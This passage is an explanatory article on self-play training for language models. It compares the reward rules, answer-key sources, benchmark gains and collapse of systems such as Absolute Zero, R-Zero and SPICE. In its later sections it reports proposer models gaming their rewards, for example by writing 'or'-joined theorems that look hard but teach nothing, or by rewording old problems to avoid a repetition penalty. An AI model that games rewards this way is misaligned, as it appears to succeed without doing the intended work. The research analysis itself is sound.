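The small model trained on CHIMERA learned from problems written by GPT-5, a much stronger model. A developer without a stronger model can try self-play, in which a model sets itself problems, attempts them and learns from the results. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, but the rules of Go determine who has won. Most questions have no comparable rules for checking an answer, so self-play for language models depends heavily on where the answer key comes from.

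### The loop

The model plays two roles: a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which answers them. A typical round has six steps.

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. A filter removes problems that are badly formatted or impossible to check.
3. A program, a source document or a vote among the solver's own answers supplies the answer key.
4. The solver attempts each problem several times and earns a reward for every answer that matches the key.
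5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded problems and answers more likely, and the next round begins.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

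*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a model and trains them in turn, one to write mathematics problems and the other to solve them. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) returns to a single model, which sees a passage from the web when it writes questions but not when it solves them.

### Rewarding the right difficulty

The proposer earns the most for problems that the solver gets right sometimes but not always, because the solver learns only from those. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in six earns 0.25.

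R-Zero takes ten answers from the solver and treats the most common one as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|.

The proposer receives a reward of 1 for a problem if five of the solver's ten answers agree, and 0.4 if eight do. The reward then drops by the share of the batch with similar wording, so 0.4 becomes 0.3 if that share is a tenth. The trained proposer writes 8,000 problems, and the solver trains only on those where three to seven of its ten answers agree.

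SPICE's reward also peaks at one half but falls more gently. The table compares the three rewards, leaving out penalties.

| Share of answers matching the key | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Liu and colleagues tried all three rewards in SPICE with Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The model's average score over 11 tests was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with SPICE's. Absolute Zero's reward may have done worst because problems that the solver almost never gets right are often faulty.

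### Where the answer key comes from

Running a program gives the most reliable answer key. Absolute Zero runs each proposed program twice and drops it if it crashes or gives two different outputs. The key doesn't depend on the model's own answer, but the method works only for problems that a computer can check. *Self-Questioning Language Models* uses a weaker version for programming problems, in which the proposer also writes five tests for the solver's program. A computer runs the tests, but the proposer may have got the expected results wrong.

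A source document allows a wider range of questions. In SPICE, the proposer reads a document containing the answer, and the solver has to answer without it. Majurski and Matuszek's writer models had the same advantage. From a passage about the solar system, an early version of the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon. A later version invented a planet whose moon produces perfect eclipses and asked for the planet's distance from its star, with numbers chosen so that the answer matched a distance in the passage. Harder questions like this depend more on the proposer's reasoning, so the document offers less protection against a wrong answer key.

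*Search Self-play* (2025) starts with a set of known answers. The proposer searches for material and writes a question that leads to one of them. The solver then tries the question using the proposer's search results, to check that the question can be answered.

A vote among the solver's own answers can supply the answer key without any outside source. R-Zero uses a vote for all its problems, and *Self-Questioning Language Models* uses one for arithmetic and algebra. The latter paper considers letting the proposer supply the key, but sees no reason to trust it more than the solver, since both are the same model. It acknowledges that nothing in the training loop can correct the model if it keeps agreeing on a wrong answer.

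### How a vote rewards a shared error

Suppose the solver misreads the ferry notice 60% of the time and answers "four", and correctly answers "two" the other 40%. In a typical set of ten attempts, it answers "four" six times and "two" four times. The majority vote makes "four" the key, so the six wrong answers each earn a reward of 1 and the four correct ones earn nothing. The proposer earns 0.8 for this question under R-Zero's rule.

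Training then makes "four" more likely, so it is more likely to win the next vote too. The table assumes ten answers per vote, with ties broken at random.

| Chance of answering "four" | Chance of answering "two" | Chance that the vote picks "four" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 73% |
| 70% | 30% | 90% |
| 80% | 20% | 98% |

The solver's rewards rise as its accuracy falls. The same repetition of errors inflates a model's score on its own test, but here the repetition also changes the model.

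Voting helps the model just as much when the right answer is the most common one. If a solver is right 60% of the time, voting produces a correct answer key 73% of the time, and training on that key makes the solver more accurate. The method therefore depends on the solver's most common answer usually being right, which becomes less likely as the proposer learns to write harder problems.

### Gains on human-written tests

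The closest comparison with human-written problems comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B on R-Zero's problems, on human-labelled ones and on a mixture.

| Training problems | Seven mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| R-Zero | 49.9 | 31.1 |
| Human-labelled | 50.6 | 32.1 |
| Mixture | 51.0 | 33.1 |

Training with R-Zero produced about nine-tenths of the gain in mathematics that training on human-labelled problems did. The difference is too small to mean much, and elsewhere the paper gives the human-trained model's mathematics average as 49.0. Training with R-Zero first and then on human-labelled problems gave an average of 51.3. For the eight-billion-parameter version, the average was 53.2 with human-labelled problems alone and 56.8 with R-Zero first. Some of the gain from using R-Zero first may come from the extra training.

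Absolute Zero's main result is harder to interpret because the two models it compares started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero's best model started from the version specialised in programming and averaged 50.4 across programming and mathematics. The best model trained on human-curated problems, of which it had 57,000, started from the general version and averaged 48.6. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored 46.8, which is below 48.6 and about level with the 46.3 of a model trained on 8,500 curated problems.

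With the programming version, Absolute Zero clearly beat the models trained on curated problems, the best of which averaged 44.3. But most of those models had trained on only mathematics or only programming, which put them at a disadvantage in a combined average. Several models trained on curated mathematics problems beat Absolute Zero at mathematics, where the best averaged 45.8 and Absolute Zero averaged 39.1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, training on curated problems gave the higher overall average, 20.5 to 19.2.

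Absolute Zero's improvement in mathematics is still impressive, since its model practised only on small programs. The programming version's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Larger models also gained more in mathematics, from 7.7 points with three billion parameters to 22.8 with 14 billion.

Liu and colleagues reran the two earlier systems alongside SPICE on four models. They also tried a fixed proposer, Qwen3-32B, which is much larger than the models it wrote questions for. The figures are averages over 11 tests.

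| Model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger fixed proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best on all four, but the comparison includes no model trained on human-written problems. The size of its lead also needs an independent check, because in 19 of the 44 individual results, SPICE's score is identical to the best other score for that model and test, far more often than chance would explain.

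*Self-Questioning Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-3B improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format still raised its score on the equations to 55.3%, so about 70% of the full gain there may have come from learning the format. The paper also reports the best test score from each training run, which is somewhat better than a user would get without a test to show when to stop training.

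### How the loop wears out

R-Zero's gains didn't last. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini check samples of the voted keys as they trained Qwen3-4B.

| Training steps | Keys correct, according to GPT-4o | Keys correct, according to Gemini | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 30 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 45 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 60 | not reported | 42% | 46.5 |

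The two checkers give different levels, but both show a steep fall. The model's score peaked at 45 steps and then dropped, though it stayed above its starting score of 42.6. Smaller models peaked earlier.

Wrong keys can't fully explain the decline. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when about 71% of its keys were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Results were worse when a single model filled both roles. Only 33% of its keys were correct after 45 steps, and its score peaked after the first round.

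Loss of variety is another likely cause. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of problems in the same batch. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a proposer can avoid such a penalty by returning to old problems in later rounds or testing the same skill in new words. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that proposers stagnate early and that standard measures of variety don't detect this. Keeping the problems varied raised an eight-billion-parameter solver's average by 4.4 points.

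Proposers also learn to write problems that earn rewards but don't help the solver improve. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% in the original collection. The solver could prove many of these theorems, but they didn't help it with the problems the researchers wanted solved.

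### Checking the questions or checking the answers

Researchers have often tried to prevent collapse by improving the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether controlling which problems enter training matters more. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to predict the output of programs it wrote itself. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The researchers repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language where every program has exactly one answer.

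| Rewards based on | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| The program's real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| The model's own answers | On | 67% | 60% |
| The program's real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| The model's own answers | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, the model learned almost as well from its own answers as from the real outputs. Without it, training in Python collapsed even when rewards were based on the real outputs, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, agreement approached 100% within about 200 steps while accuracy approached zero.

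When the filter let through 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training problems rose from 16 to 44 points, but its accuracy on a separate test barely changed. When the filter let through 40%, accuracy on that test fell to 0.4%, yet the average over a broader set of tests still looked normal. A developer who watches only the rewards or a broad average could easily miss the collapse.

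These results come from one small model and from problems that are unusually easy to filter. Running a program twice shows whether its answer is stable, but word problems and history questions have no equally simple check. R-Zero keeps problems on which three to seven answers agree, which is a much weaker filter because answers can disagree on a clear problem as well as a confusing one.

### Whether newer systems removed the ceiling

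A good filter prevents collapse, but the model can still run out of useful problems. In Pu and colleagues' filtered runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's late problems were suitable for training. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Loosening the filter didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time, but they didn't test this.

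Bailey and colleagues took 3,323 theorems from existing collections of school and undergraduate mathematics and gave them to their model to prove. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one for practice. A third copy of the model, called the guide, scored the practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was the difficulty reward multiplied by this score.

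This made the estimated long-run limit on the share of theorems proved 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. After 6.3 million attempts, the seven-billion-parameter model had proved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model could prove with four attempts per theorem. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had trained on those theorems and had far more attempts. It shows that self-play can help solve a fixed set of hard problems, but not that the smaller model is generally better at proving theorems.

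The outside theorems seem to have mattered more than the guide. Without the guide, the estimated limit fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%. When the proposer had neither the guide nor the unsolved theorems to work from, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The guide also relied on human work, because the researchers had read many generated theorems and rewritten its instructions to penalise the faults they found. Bailey and colleagues raised the limit, but even their full system has an estimated limit of about two-thirds of the theorems.

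Other systems use different kinds of outside help or extend the loop to new tasks. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses disagreement between different models, which can expose an error that one model makes consistently but not one that they all share. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents and reports that they match or exceed strong systems trained on curated questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a role that writes code to draw pictures, so that a model can set itself visual problems, and *LongZero* (2026) applies self-play to reasoning over long texts. Widening the range of tasks does not in itself make the gains last.

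### What has to come from outside

People don't have to write the questions. Qwen3-4B learned nearly as much mathematics from R-Zero's problems as from human-labelled ones. The training loop depends most on an outside check that rejects faulty questions, such as a computer that runs the programs or checks the proofs. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, rejecting faulty questions mattered more than whether the rewards came from correct answers.

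For the gains to continue, the proposer also needs new material. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-play stalls when the generated problems contain nothing new that the model can learn, so the system must seek out new information. The experiments broadly support this. Unsolved theorems supplied the new information for Bailey and colleagues, and web documents supplied it for SPICE, where removing them lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 43.9 to 40.7. It is unknown how long a supply of documents can keep a model improving, and nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

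The developer also needs a test from outside the loop to decide when to stop training. R-Zero's score peaked at 45 steps with the four-billion-parameter model but at 15 with the smallest, so the best number of steps for one model is a poor guide for another.
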